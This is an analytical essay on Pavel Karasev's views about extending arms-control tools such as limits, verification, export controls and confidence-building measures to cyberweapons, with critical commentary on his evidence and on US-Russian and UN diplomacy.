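# Pavel Karasev on Applying Arms Control to Cyberspace

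## Who Karasev is and what arms control consists of

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they hold or how they use them. Diplomats developed its best-known methods during the Cold War for weapons that inspectors could count, such as missiles and tanks. Pavel Karasev, a Russian political scientist, studies a newer kind of weapon, software that one state uses to damage or disrupt another's systems. His writings bear on whether the Cold War methods can also restrain what states do with malicious software.

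Karasev usually calls cyberspace the "ICT environment" (information and communication technologies), which includes networks, devices, software and the information they carry. In *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), he wrote that cyberweapons are essentially specialised software. Their components include zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that have no fix yet. Anyone with money can buy these or hire people who know how to use them. *Evolution of National Approaches to Cyber Warfare* (2022) cites an estimate that more than 60 states already had such tools in 2015.

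### Career and main texts

In 2013 Karasev was a postgraduate at Moscow State University's Faculty of World Politics. His conference paper that year, *Кибероборона России и США* ("The Cyber Defence of Russia and the United States"), compared the two countries' concepts of cyber defence, and that comparison has stayed near the centre of his work. By 2020 he was a senior researcher in Moscow at the Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), which is part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. As of 2022 he also held a post at Moscow State University's Center for Information Security Issues, in the Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics.

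IMEMO also has expertise in arms control. Its *Russian and International Security* (2022) lists Karasev as having worked on the Russian edition of the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Alexey Arbatov and Sergey Oznobishchev led the editing. Arbatov, a specialist in nuclear arms control, had earlier co-edited the volume that included Karasev's chapter "Militarization of Cyberspace" (2018, in Russian). Karasev has since cited that chapter to support his claims that Russia and the West want different things from rules on cyber conflict, and that nobody can yet guarantee that a cyberweapon will comply with the humanitarian-law principles of proportionality and distinction.

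Karasev then turned to nuclear forces. His chapter *Cyber Threats to Strategic Stability* (2019) covers the networks, warning satellites and supply chains those forces depend on, and closes with the idea of a Russian-American code of conduct. *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, published in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, reworks much of the same material into a longer argument and adds export controls and a fuller treatment of artificial intelligence. His chapter *Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) deals only with military AI, including the danger that rival claims to leadership will start an arms race.

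Two articles followed in 2021. One covered Joe Biden's first steps in cyberspace policy. The other, *Thomas Theorem, methodology of Information Operations and applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Karasev, Sokolov and Sharyapov, 2021), studied how political actors try to influence public opinion. The 2022 article on cyber warfare traced about twenty years of military doctrine in the United States, NATO, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. It appears under both a Russian and an English title, so it is easy to mistake for two studies.

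None of the studies from 2019 onwards has arms control as its main subject. Their proposals are short and mostly come near the end, after a long account of threats and doctrines. Readers have to piece together Karasev's view of arms control from these closing pages and from remarks elsewhere in the studies.

### The tools

In a textbook chapter, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) write that arms control aims to prevent conflict and make relations between states more stable. States can pursue this by making the use of a particular weapon less likely or by regulating its use, which also saves them money on armament. The approaches listed in the chapter range from limiting or reducing the number of weapons, to disarmament, which reduces the number to zero, to banning a weapon altogether.

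All of these are forms of limitation, meaning an agreed ceiling or ban on a kind of weapon or its use. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set ceilings on five categories of heavy equipment, including tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, and required parties to get rid of any surplus. Oznobishchev and Konstantin Bogdanov, whose chapter follows Karasev's in the same volume, write that 56,000 weapons and pieces of equipment were destroyed as a result. Such a ceiling needs a unit that the parties can count. Tanks worked well because they are large, slow to build and hard to hide, and because both sides could agree on what a tank was.

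A ceiling is of little use if a party can exceed it unnoticed, so the larger treaties included verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, each side posted inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country to monitor what left it. Both treaties have since collapsed, but a paper on a possible cyber treaty with Russia, published by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, treats them as successes that offer "ample lessons" for such a negotiation. Karasev is less optimistic about verification, at least for AI. In *Military Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that no one can verify whether an AI system has absorbed a restriction placed on it.

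Under export control, states that make a sensitive product agree to require licenses for its sale abroad, hoping to slow its spread to states and groups outside the agreement. Karasev discusses the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" and systems for surveillance of network communications to their control lists. Karasev regards intrusion software as a component of cyberweapons, and he thinks the arrangement could have slowed their spread considerably.

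In 2017, however, the members added two exceptions. One covers reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The other covers exchanging information needed to deal with a cyber incident. Defenders depend on both, which is a good reason for the exceptions. Karasev complains that they also create the conditions for "quasi-legal proliferation" of the technology behind cyberweapons. He names no weapon that has spread this way, so his complaint is best read as a warning about a loophole.

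Confidence-building measures are steps, such as a hotline or an exchange of information, that make one state less likely to misread another. They do not require states to reduce their arsenals. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. Anatoly Streltsov applies the idea to computer networks in *Confidence-Building Measures and the Future of the Global Information Infrastructure*, written when he was vice-director of Moscow State University's Information Security Institute. States would share information about their technologies and strategies to lower the risk of a surprise attack on essential information infrastructure. Streltsov calls confidence "the only tool" for international cooperation on cyber matters.

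The US and Russian presidents issued a joint statement on confidence-building in cyberspace in 2013, and the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have adopted 16 non-binding measures. Karasev finds the 2013 statement instructive mainly because the two governments issued it when there was no multilateral agreement or common terminology. If he is right, states can take at least this kind of step before they agree on what a cyberweapon is, though they could hardly set a ceiling on cyberweapons without that definition.

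Declaratory pledges require even less machinery. A government announces that it will not do a certain thing, as China did in 1964 when it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The pledge restricts use but not possession. Other states cannot inspect it and can only judge whether the government's forces and plans look consistent with it. Karasev wants states to reconsider Vladimir Putin's 2020 proposal for a global agreement not to strike first by cyber means, which was modelled on the nuclear pledge. Everyone would know if a nuclear attack had broken the pledge, but the victim of a cyberattack would first have to establish who carried it out.

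### Why he starts from strategic stability

States can use these tools for many purposes, but Karasev is mostly interested in avoiding nuclear war. His 2020 article therefore begins with the joint statement that the United States and the Soviet Union issued in Washington on 1 June 1990. The two governments defined strategic stability as a relationship between them that removes incentives for a nuclear first strike. A government has a motive to fire first if it believes it can destroy most of the other side's weapons, or if it fears that it will lose its own by waiting. When both sides have forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate, neither gains by firing first.

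He says he starts there partly because that was when the two nuclear superpowers agreed on a meaning, which he considers still relevant thirty years later. He knows that others want to revise the concept or drop it. In a June 2016 statement, Russia and China spoke instead of "global strategic stability", which extends the idea from nuclear forces to international security as a whole.

Karasev doesn't say so outright, but the older, narrower definition also gives him a test for new technologies that the wider one could not. He can ask whether a technology makes strategic weapons less likely to survive or gives someone a reason to fire first. If autonomous sea drones could find missile submarines, which are currently very hard to locate, the incentive to strike first would grow. But if AI made the analysis of warning-sensor data more accurate, the risk of a mistaken launch would fall, particularly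 for a country such as Russia that plans to launch on warning (before incoming missiles land). In Karasev's 2019 account, the clearest cyber danger is interference with the satellites that watch for missile attacks. An intruder who disabled them, or made them report a nonexistent attack, could set off a nuclear war that neither government wanted.

The 1990 formula has two parties, both of which signed treaties and had a great deal to lose. Karasev argues that even a small country could become a great cyber power, and that in theory a terrorist organisation could acquire cyberweapons too. If such weapons can reach nuclear command systems, the formula has to account for actors that no nuclear agreement binds. A treaty between Moscow and Washington would not cover them, though it might help the two governments avoid blaming each other for a third party's actions.

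Karasev has fairly good evidence that the systems are vulnerable. He cites a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, which found critical weaknesses in almost all the major American weapons programmes that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017. He has much less evidence that cyberattacks push states towards war, so the case for acting early rests on how bad a single failure would be. He concedes that any assessment of the new technologies in nuclear command can only be hypothetical, because no one has experience with them there, and he noted in 2022 that cyberattacks had not so far led to significant escalation.

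### Information security and cybersecurity

States have to agree on what something is before they can restrain it, and Russia and the West have long described this field differently. The United States and other Western countries usually speak of cybersecurity, which concerns the safety of systems and data. Russia, China and a number of other states speak of information security. Karasev explains that the Russian concept includes technical threats, which Westerners call cyber threats, as well as "information-humanitarian" threats, his term for deliberate, harmful influence on the minds of individuals and of society. Russian strategic planning documents do not use the prefix "cyber-".

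The definitions he collects show the difference. In a 2009 agreement, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group that includes Russia and China, defined "information war" as a confrontation between states that includes damaging information systems, undermining political and social systems, and psychologically manipulating a population on a mass scale. The Pentagon's definition of "cyberspace operations" covers only the use of cyber capabilities to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace. The Russian usage reflects a view of information itself as a state asset. According to PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, Russian specialists regard information as a strategic resource and compare it to a country's gold and currency reserves.

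This matters for arms control, although Karasev does not develop the point. A ban on "information weapons" in the Russian sense could cover broadcasts, social media campaigns and political speech, while a ban on cyberweapons in the Western sense would cover only code. Streltsov also counts promoting a state's cultural values and political preferences abroad among the purposes of confidence-building, which few Western officials would expect to see alongside crisis prevention. Karasev defines a cyberweapon as specialised software, which is close to the Western definition, so Russian and Western usage can agree on this narrower category.

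By 2022 Karasev thought that the concepts had moved closer together over the previous few years. Britain's 2022 cyber strategy describes offensive operations as manipulating data to achieve effects that may be physical, virtual or "cognitive", and the French defence ministry counts disinformation among cyberattacks. Germany's definition, from 2016, remains purely technical. This is thin evidence for a general trend, but it shows that two important Western governments discuss effects on people's minds in documents that one would once have expected to cover only networks.

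Cooperation did not improve as a result. Karasev thinks the accumulated disputes came into the open and effectively undermined joint work. He attributes this to the two sides' different approaches, since by then they understood the threats in much the same way. He had described those approaches three years earlier: Russia gives priority to preventing conflict in the ICT environment, while Western countries want a legal framework for the military use of ICTs, including in self-defence.

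His verdict needs some qualification because, as he also notes in his article, Russia and the United States jointly drafted a UN resolution on the subject in late 2021. He submitted the article in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and asked in it what form cooperation could take under the new political realities. Russian officials have seen no recovery since. At a security forum in May 2026, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov said that international information security had deteriorated over the past year, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

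## Why limits and verification are hard to apply to cyberweapons

Even if Moscow and Washington were on good terms, their negotiators would still have to decide what to limit and how to verify those limits, and both are unusually hard with cyberweapons. Most of Karasev's reasons follow from two facts: the weapon is software, and the network it travels over helps hide the sender.

### What a cyberweapon costs

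A state that wants nuclear weapons needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large and conspicuous. Karasev wrote in 2020 that cyberattacks require only ordinary personal computers with internet access. In the Russian version of his 2022 article, he describes a black market in vulnerabilities and hackers, and concludes that cyberweapons are easy to acquire and that more and more actors will acquire them.

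Sheptukhina (2026), writing in *Diplomat Magazine*, names material scarcity, state monopoly and verification as the foundations of nuclear arms control. A black market in software largely removes the first two.

Karasev thinks a cyberattack comparable in its effects to a weapon of mass destruction would take time, money and a team of specialists working with models of the target. As a benchmark, he uses Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran and was discovered in 2010. He puts its cost at $100 million.

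That estimate comes from Costin Raiu of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company. Karasev took it from Threatpost's *Cost of Doing APT Business Dropping*, a news report on a talk Raiu gave in 2014 ("APT", short for advanced persistent threat, is the industry's term for a well-funded hacking group). Raiu said that $100 million was not a lot of money, only "the cost of several missiles", but his main point was that prices were falling. He thought that a campaign called NetTraveler had cost about $500,000 and a later one, Icefog, no more than $10,000. But the Icefog group stole documents, so its small budget is weak evidence of what it costs to break centrifuges.

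There is better evidence that a second Stuxnet would be cheaper. In a 2013 blog post, *More on Stuxnet*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier quotes an estimate by Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers wanted the damage to look like poor reliability. Langner believed that they had built a working copy of the Iranian centrifuge cascade and run it with real uranium hexafluoride, the gas that such centrifuges enrich. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could skip much of this. Combining the two estimates gives a very rough figure of under $50 million for a cruder version, which many governments could afford.

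Langner's account also counts against Karasev's claim that a powerful attack would not require an advanced industrial and scientific base. Few organisations could build and run a test cascade. Stuxnet may therefore be a poor guide to what a small country or a terrorist group could do, at least against a target this specialised.

### Tracing an attack

Karasev describes the ICT environment as cross-border and anonymous. An attack can come from anywhere with a connection, and existing tools cannot identify its source both quickly and accurately. Investigators typically compare the code with earlier attacks, trace the servers that controlled it, and look for clues such as language settings. A careful attacker can mislead them by working through computers in third countries and imitating another group's habits.

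Monitoring network traffic would not catch every attack either. Stuxnet reached isolated Iranian facilities on a portable storage device, which an employee may have planted as early as the construction phase. In his chapter for IMEMO's *Russia* (2019), Karasev wrote that there was still no direct evidence of who carried out the attack. The belief that the United States and Israel were involved rested on press reports, though some of these quoted officials.

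In a "false flag" attack, a third party tries to make the victim blame somebody else. Karasev considers this particularly dangerous during a crisis, or when the target is a dam or a nuclear power station. He gives no example, but one occurred in 2018, when malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The code contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. About a month later, Kaspersky Lab's researchers showed that someone had forged one of the most convincing traces. American prosecutors eventually charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Moscow denied involvement.

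So investigators can see through a false flag, and attribution is less hopeless than Karasev sometimes makes it sound. But he is right that it can take too long. Even a quick investigation can take a month, while leaders who plan to launch their missiles on warning would have only minutes to decide.

### What inspectors would have to count

New START offers a useful comparison between nuclear and cyber verification, though Karasev does not work through one himself. The treaty, in force from 2011 until February 2026, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Twice a year the two governments exchanged figures for their warheads, missiles and launchers. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number. Inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The method worked until Russia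 suspended its participation in 2023. Arbatov wrote in the same 2019 IMEMO volume that both countries had met their obligations by the February 2018 deadline.

Suppose the treaty limited exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a vulnerability. Each side would have to declare a number, but it's unclear what that number would mean. Exploits can be copied freely, and a thousand copies of one are hardly more threatening than the original. A single exploit for a popular operating system could threaten millions of machines, far more than a hundred exploits for obsolete software might. The parties would also have to agree on how to count weapons like Stuxnet, which used four zero-day vulnerabilities and could be counted as one weapon or four. And when a software company fixes a flaw, part of a declared arsenal could quickly lose its value without either government doing anything.

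Inspection would be harder still. A missile needs a silo, a submarine or a large vehicle, but an exploit fits on a memory stick that could be kept in any ministry or contractor's office. A party can prove it has destroyed a surplus missile by cutting it up in front of witnesses, but deleting a file doesn't prove the exploit is gone, because there may be a backup. The worst problem is that inspection could make an exploit useless. Inspectors can count covered warheads without making the missile any less useful, but an inspector who examines an exploit learns which flaw to repair at home, and could also copy the method and use it. Each government would therefore have a strong reason to conceal its best exploits, even if it intended to respect the ceiling.

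Specialists taking other approaches reach similar conclusions. Reinhold, in a dissertation written from a technical perspective, writes that many established arms control measures do not work in cyberspace because of its technical characteristics, and that even the concept of a weapon starts to blur there. Natalia Romashkina, Karasev's colleague at IMEMO, said in a 2023 text that she could not currently see a way to extend arms control to cyberweapons.

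A ban on use would not require knowing how many exploits anyone had, but it would depend entirely on attribution.

### Dual use and the Wassenaar exceptions

Even if an inspector found an exploit, they could not tell from it what its owner wanted it for, because defenders need exploits too. A company that tests a bank's security breaks in much as a criminal would, often with the same programs. This dual use is the main reason the export controls on "intrusion software" ran into difficulty.

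The 2013 Wassenaar text covered products for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The technology control alarmed security researchers. A researcher who explains to a foreign software company exactly how someone could exploit a flaw in its product may be passing on knowledge of how to develop intrusion software, and would then need a license. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the controls in 2015, Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. The department withdrew its draft. The United States tried and failed to renegotiate the controls in 2016, but the Wassenaar members agreed on the exceptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response in 2017.

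The researchers have a strong case against export licensing. While the finder of a flaw waits for a license, the flaw stays open and someone less scrupulous may find it. Specialists dealing with an attack that has reached several countries need to exchange samples within hours. Independent researchers, who can't afford export lawyers, might stop reporting what they find. Licensing also wouldn't stop a dealer who is willing to break the law.

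Karasev doesn't weigh these arguments when he complains of "quasi-legal proliferation". The wording he quotes is also narrower than his objection suggests, because both exceptions apply only when the recipient is responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. A broker who sold an exploit to a foreign spy agency could not honestly rely on either.

One way Karasev could be right is that a vulnerability report made for defensive reasons might end up serving an attack if the body that coordinates a country's repairs belongs to an intelligence service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Karasev notes that both agencies continuously look for vulnerabilities and disclose only some of them, keeping others for possible intelligence use, though he doesn't connect this with Wassenaar.

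Karasev's fuller example is the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which he dates to 2008. Officials use it to decide whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw or keep it secret. They may keep it secret if it would be useful for surveillance, law enforcement or national security. Karasev notes that one of the documents behind the process was a plan for coordinating "offensive capabilities", which he takes as a hint of what the national security uses are. He thinks states want databases of vulnerabilities from which they can "produce" cyberweapons.

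That is plausible, although a plan's title is weak evidence of how officials make particular decisions. The US National Security Agency said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that figure doesn't show how dangerous the rest were. Karasev doesn't discuss how Russian agencies handle the flaws they find. Still, withheld vulnerabilities are the closest thing a government has to a stockpile of cyberweapons, and they are valuable only while they remain secret. According to PIR Center, the Russian security executive Natalia Kaspersky has proposed a non-proliferation convention. Such a convention would have to deal with governments that have strong reasons not to disclose what they hold.

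### Why cyberattacks have not started a war

No cyberattack had led to significant military escalation when Karasev wrote, and he has to explain why, since all this might suggest that the ICT environment should be extremely unstable. Attacks are frequent. He cites Yuri Borisov, then a Russian deputy prime minister, who said that hackers had attacked the country's critical infrastructure more often in the first half of 2021 than in all of 2020.

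In his chapter for IMEMO's *Russia* (2022), Karasev proposes two main reasons. One is that the major states have drawn "red lines" by indicating which attacks and how much damage they would not accept. NATO's members declared in June 2021 that the cumulative effect of malicious cyber activity might in some circumstances amount to an armed attack. The other is that attribution is slow and uncertain. But he also says that this uncertainty makes mistaken responses and unintended escalation more likely, especially if victims "hack back" at whoever seems to have attacked them. The Russian version refers to automatic counterattacks, which would make it even less likely that doubts would delay a response.

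Karasev doesn't explain how uncertainty can have both effects. Which one it has probably depends on the circumstances. A government at peace that doesn't know who attacked it can wait, and may eventually decide to do nothing. In a crisis, the same government already has a suspect and very little time, so it may take ambiguous evidence as confirmation.

The two reasons are also hard to reconcile. A red line deters only attackers who expect the victim to identify them. If attribution is as poor as Karasev says, red lines should not restrain anyone very much, and if they do work, attackers must think they have a fair chance of getting caught. In one of his own examples, the United States carried out a cyberattack in June 2019 on Iranian units that it linked to attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman. The press reported the operation within days, citing American officials, so Iran almost certainly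 knew who was responsible, yet no war followed. Limited damage and a shared wish to avoid fighting seem to explain this better than anonymity does.

In 2020 Karasev complained that states had no agreed technical framework for attributing cyberattacks quickly and precisely. This suggests that he does not think ignorance about who is responsible keeps the peace, and that he fears the mistakes it can cause more than he values the restraint it may encourage.

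His list of factors that raise the risk is longer. The UN's norms for state behaviour are not binding, and no treaty defines where one state's part of the ICT environment ends and another's begins. Some governments publicly name culprits without, in his view, proving their guilt. Low barriers to entry bring in more actors who could stage a false-flag attack. He thinks attacks on critical infrastructure and military systems are the most dangerous, and he worries about the digital technology that nuclear powers are adding to their command systems.

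Karasev ranks political will highest among the factors. He says a number of countries intend to use destructive cyber capabilities more actively despite the risks. The Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy introduced "persistent engagement" and "defend forward", which he interprets as permission for continuous covert operations in the networks of potential adversaries. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, said in 2019 that the message to Russia and others was "you will pay a price". Karasev also cites a *New York Times* report that American agencies had penetrated Russian power-grid systems, though elsewhere in the Russian article he calls such reports unconfirmed evidence of the new strategy.

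All these examples are American. Karasev writes that Russian doctrine does not assign the armed forces offensive operations in the information space. He also acknowledges that Russia has created information operations forces, and calls the growth of its capabilities an "inevitable consequence" of what other states are doing. Any government could justify its own programme this way, which is a large part of why ceilings are so hard to negotiate.

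### Whether cyberweapons can obey the laws of war

Karasev also lists as a risk factor the belief, which he finds in "certain military circles", that cyber operations make it easier to respect international humanitarian law. Under that law's principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only military targets. Its principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The belief has some basis, because switching off a radar station with software may well kill fewer people than bombing it. NATO's leadership said in 2017 that cyber capabilities could be a more proportionate response than conventional weapons.

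Karasev doubts that anyone can guarantee compliance, and in the Russian article he bases this doubt on Stuxnet's spread far beyond its original target. He also reports legal specialists' view that the ICT environment has no mechanism for distinguishing civilian systems from military ones.

Stuxnet is weaker evidence than Karasev suggests. The program infected roughly 100,000 computers, but its makers wrote the destructive part to act only on a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, and most infected machines suffered no physical damage. Whether infection without damage counts as an "attack" is an open legal question. *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations*, a recent review of Russian and Western approaches, finds no well-established criteria for deciding when a cyber operation is an attack. Sari (2025), in *War and Law in a Digital World*, warns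 that as long as states disagree about how pre-digital rules apply, legal argument may become an extension of the conflict.

NotPetya would have been a better example for Karasev's argument, but he does not discuss it. In June 2017, this program spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and destroyed data on the machines it reached. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

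Stuxnet's makers designed it to confine the damage and NotPetya's did not, so some cyberweapons can come much closer to satisfying distinction than others. Karasev's doubt is therefore a weaker argument for banning all cyberweapons than for banning destructive software that spreads by itself without checking what it has reached. The narrower ban would not require anyone to count exploits. After an attack, investigators could examine the code to see whether it violated the ban, though they would still have to find out who made it.

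## The agreements and confidence-building measures he favours

Karasev wants governments to agree on how to behave in cyberspace and to have ways of stopping an incident before it escalates. None of his own proposals would require anyone to count or inspect cyberweapons.

Karasev's emphasis changed between 2020 and 2022. In 2020 he wrote that de-escalation, which Moscow and Washington had once mostly handled themselves, now required wide international discussion. Because the UN was divided, he expected rules to form first within groups of like-minded states and only then to make new US-Russian agreements possible. He also mentioned the two presidents' 2013 statement as "another possible path".

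By 2022 he was going further, and in his chapter for IMEMO he called the need for mandatory means of de-escalation obvious. He wanted states first to agree on which cyber threats endanger military and strategic stability, and then set up ways to prevent such incidents. He also wanted them to look again at Putin's proposed pledge not to strike first.

Karasev raised his demands just as relations collapsed, and he thought the collapse made them more urgent. Leaders had little time to decide, and any serious incident that one side took as crossing a red line could set off increasingly destructive responses. Still, the most specific item on his list was a pledge that Putin had proposed as a political commitment, so it would not be legally binding.

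### UN norms and like-minded groups

Since 2004 the UN has convened several Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) on ICT security. The group that reported in 2015, with members from 20 countries including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a set of voluntary norms. Karasev thinks two of them could be applied to strategic stability. Under the first, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations under international law. Under the second, they should protect their own critical infrastructure. But the first refers to infrastructure that provides "services to the public", which doesn't obviously include a missile-warning radar.

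The next GGE was supposed to work out how to apply the norms, but it failed to agree on a report in 2017. A year later the General Assembly created two competing bodies: a new GGE, in which the United States had the leading role, and an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which Russia and China had initiated and any member state could join. Karasev wrote in 2020 that the international community had split. The split was incomplete, since Russia joined the GGE and the United States took part in the OEWG, and both bodies reached consensus in 2021.

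Working with like-minded states has produced less than he expected. According to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), Russia signed information security agreements with Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2022 and with Zimbabwe in 2023. In May 2023 it submitted the concept of a binding UN convention, but only Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria co-sponsored it. None of Russia's BRICS partners (Brazil, India, China and South Africa) joined them. PIR Center suggests that Brazil, India and South Africa are more relaxed about online content than Russia and China, and less keen on government control of the internet.

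Even a successful agreement among friendly states would do little to address Karasev's main concern, because the governments most likely to misread each other in a nuclear crisis are on opposing sides.

The UN talks have proved more durable. A second OEWG finished in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. Its two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December. As EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains, the new body inherits the eleven existing norms and a directory of officials whom governments can contact about an incident. States still disagree there about whether they need a binding treaty.

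The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so any government can block a decision. At its organisational session in March 2026, Russia, with Iran's support, insisted that this rule should cover even the thematic groups' agendas and recommendations, according to Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). The Mechanism is therefore unlikely to produce new binding obligations soon. EU Cyber Direct thinks it more plausible that the contact directory will become a working tool for crises, which would give Karasev at least part of the incident prevention he wants.

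### The US-Russian measures of 2013

The 2013 statement created three lines of communication. The first linked the American and Russian computer emergency response teams, which handle attacks on networks. The second ran through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow had set up in the 1980s to exchange notices of missile launches and similar events. The third connected senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin. The presidents also created a working group that was to meet twice a year.

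These measures avoid most of the obstacles to arms control in the ICT environment. A government can ask about an attack before it knows who is responsible. The answer may be a lie, but even a false denial shows the victim that the other side would rather not escalate. The technicians can also compare what they have found.

The United States and Russia had to negotiate over what to call the subject, and they settled on threats "to or in the use of" ICTs. PIR Center explains that the Americans contributed "to", meaning attacks on systems and data, and the Russians added "in the use of", which also covers harmful content.

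The working group met once, in November 2013, before the Obama administration froze the group's parent presidential commission because of the conflict over Ukraine. The communication lines lasted longer. In October 2016, according to American press reports, the administration used the line between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The warning got through, but hackers had already leaked Democratic Party emails, and the two governments have never agreed on who was behind the leak.

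Putin and Donald Trump tried again in July 2017, when they discussed a joint cybersecurity unit at a summit in Hamburg. Members of Congress objected, and Trump dropped the idea within days.

In June 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry said that hotlines with the United States were still working, Moscow 24 reported. It is unclear whether these include the cyber lines.

### The working group of 2021

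Putin and Joe Biden made the most productive attempt, at their Geneva summit in June 2021. According to Karasev, one task of the resulting working group was to develop a common understanding of which critical infrastructure was off limits. Biden had given Putin a list of 16 sectors.

In practice the officials concentrated on ransomware, malicious software that locks victims' data until they pay. By September the two countries were again using a 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases after years of disuse, and their emergency response teams were exchanging information about attacks. In January 2022 Russia's Federal Security Service arrested several members of the REvil ransomware gang and said it had acted on an American request.

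The two governments then extended their cooperation to the UN, where they had been promoting rival resolutions. They submitted a joint text in October 2021, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December. It warned that states were increasingly likely to use ICTs in future conflicts, and it mentioned the possibility of "additional binding obligations, if appropriate". Karasev saw this as a success to build on, but the words "if appropriate" allowed Washington to support the text without accepting that such obligations would ever be appropriate.

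The group made progress on crime, where both governments could gain by arresting criminals who worked for neither. It made much less progress on the military questions that interest Karasev. PIR Center reports that the two sides exchanged lists of critical infrastructure but went no further, although Russian officials particularly wanted to discuss attacks on military command systems. Washington suspended the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Karasev wrote that year that Russian officials hoped the Americans would return.

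In June 2026 Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there was no dialogue on strategic stability, although Washington had signalled that it might discuss some aspects, according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Ernest Chernukhin, a Foreign Ministry official who works on information security, said in November that Russia was open to talks with the West and that Russian and American positions were close on some points, Vesti reported.

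Disputes outside the field ended all three attempts, over Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 and over election interference in 2017. This is a serious problem for confidence-building, since governments tend to stop talking when they most need to. The hotline used in 2016 had survived the freeze of 2014, which suggests that a line that needs no regular meetings is more durable than a working group.

### The OSCE's sixteen measures

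Karasev doesn't discuss the OSCE's measures in his 2020 article or in either of his 2022 texts. This is a curious gap, because Russia and the United States both belong to the OSCE, and it has kept its measures through several crises. It also falls outside the two routes he described in 2020, like-minded groups and bilateral channels.

The OSCE adopted eleven measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016, in a decision that lists all sixteen. States are to name a contact point for incidents and update its details every year. They may consult each other to reduce the risk of misperception, describe their national strategies, and submit lists of the terms they use, with definitions, since they have no agreed vocabulary. The 2016 additions cover cooperation on protecting critical infrastructure and encourage the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities, which the Wassenaar exceptions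 also protect.

All of this is voluntary, and each state decides how much to reveal. A government can take part by submitting a published strategy document, without disclosing anything about its offensive units.

In 2016 a small group from the University of Florence, later joined by specialists from other universities, analysed why states were carrying out the 2013 measures so poorly. The researchers collected open and closed data, surveyed and interviewed officials from OSCE countries, and discussed their findings at several seminars. CSSII's *OSCE: implementation problems of the Confidence Building Measures* describes the project in an account of a seminar at Moscow State University's Institute of Information Security Issues. Karasev gives an email address at that institute in his 2022 article, but the account does not mention him, so the findings can't be taken as his.

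The group found that some governments, particularly in the South Caucasus, Central Asia and parts of southern and western Europe, were much less aware of cyber risks than others and had not put the subject on their agendas. Many did not know what the OSCE could offer them. States also differed greatly in money, technology and expertise. The researchers thought the shortage of staff was the biggest obstacle.

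Training and money could fix much of this. But the diagnosis doesn't explain the failures between Washington and Moscow, which have plenty of specialists and know what the OSCE does. Their problem is distrust, which the seminar's preferred remedy, unofficial contacts between scholars, can only partly address.

A later paper by interface, a European think tank, maps how states carry out such measures in the OSCE, the UN and several regional bodies. It finds that work is still needed to establish which measures states actively apply and which rest on "implicit actions".

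### Nuclear command and missile defence

Karasev explains what cooperation should protect more clearly than how it should do so. In 2020 he prioritised recommendations for reducing third-party threats to nuclear command systems and missile defence. He doesn't say why he pairs the two, but both rely on warning data from radars and satellites, and people have only minutes to act on it.

The reference to third parties is politically useful because two governments can cooperate against an outside intruder without either admitting that it probes the other's systems. But it leaves out the two states' own intrusions, which are the hardest part of the problem because American and Russian agencies are probably the intruders best able to get in.

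These systems used to get some protection from their age. They were built for one purpose, weren't connected to public networks and used old components that were unlikely to contain hidden functions. Karasev argues that modernisation is removing these advantages, since each upgrade or repair can introduce new weaknesses. He cites research on Britain's nuclear missile submarines, which run a modified version of Windows XP. Being cut off from networks at sea doesn't protect them if someone planted malicious code during maintenance.

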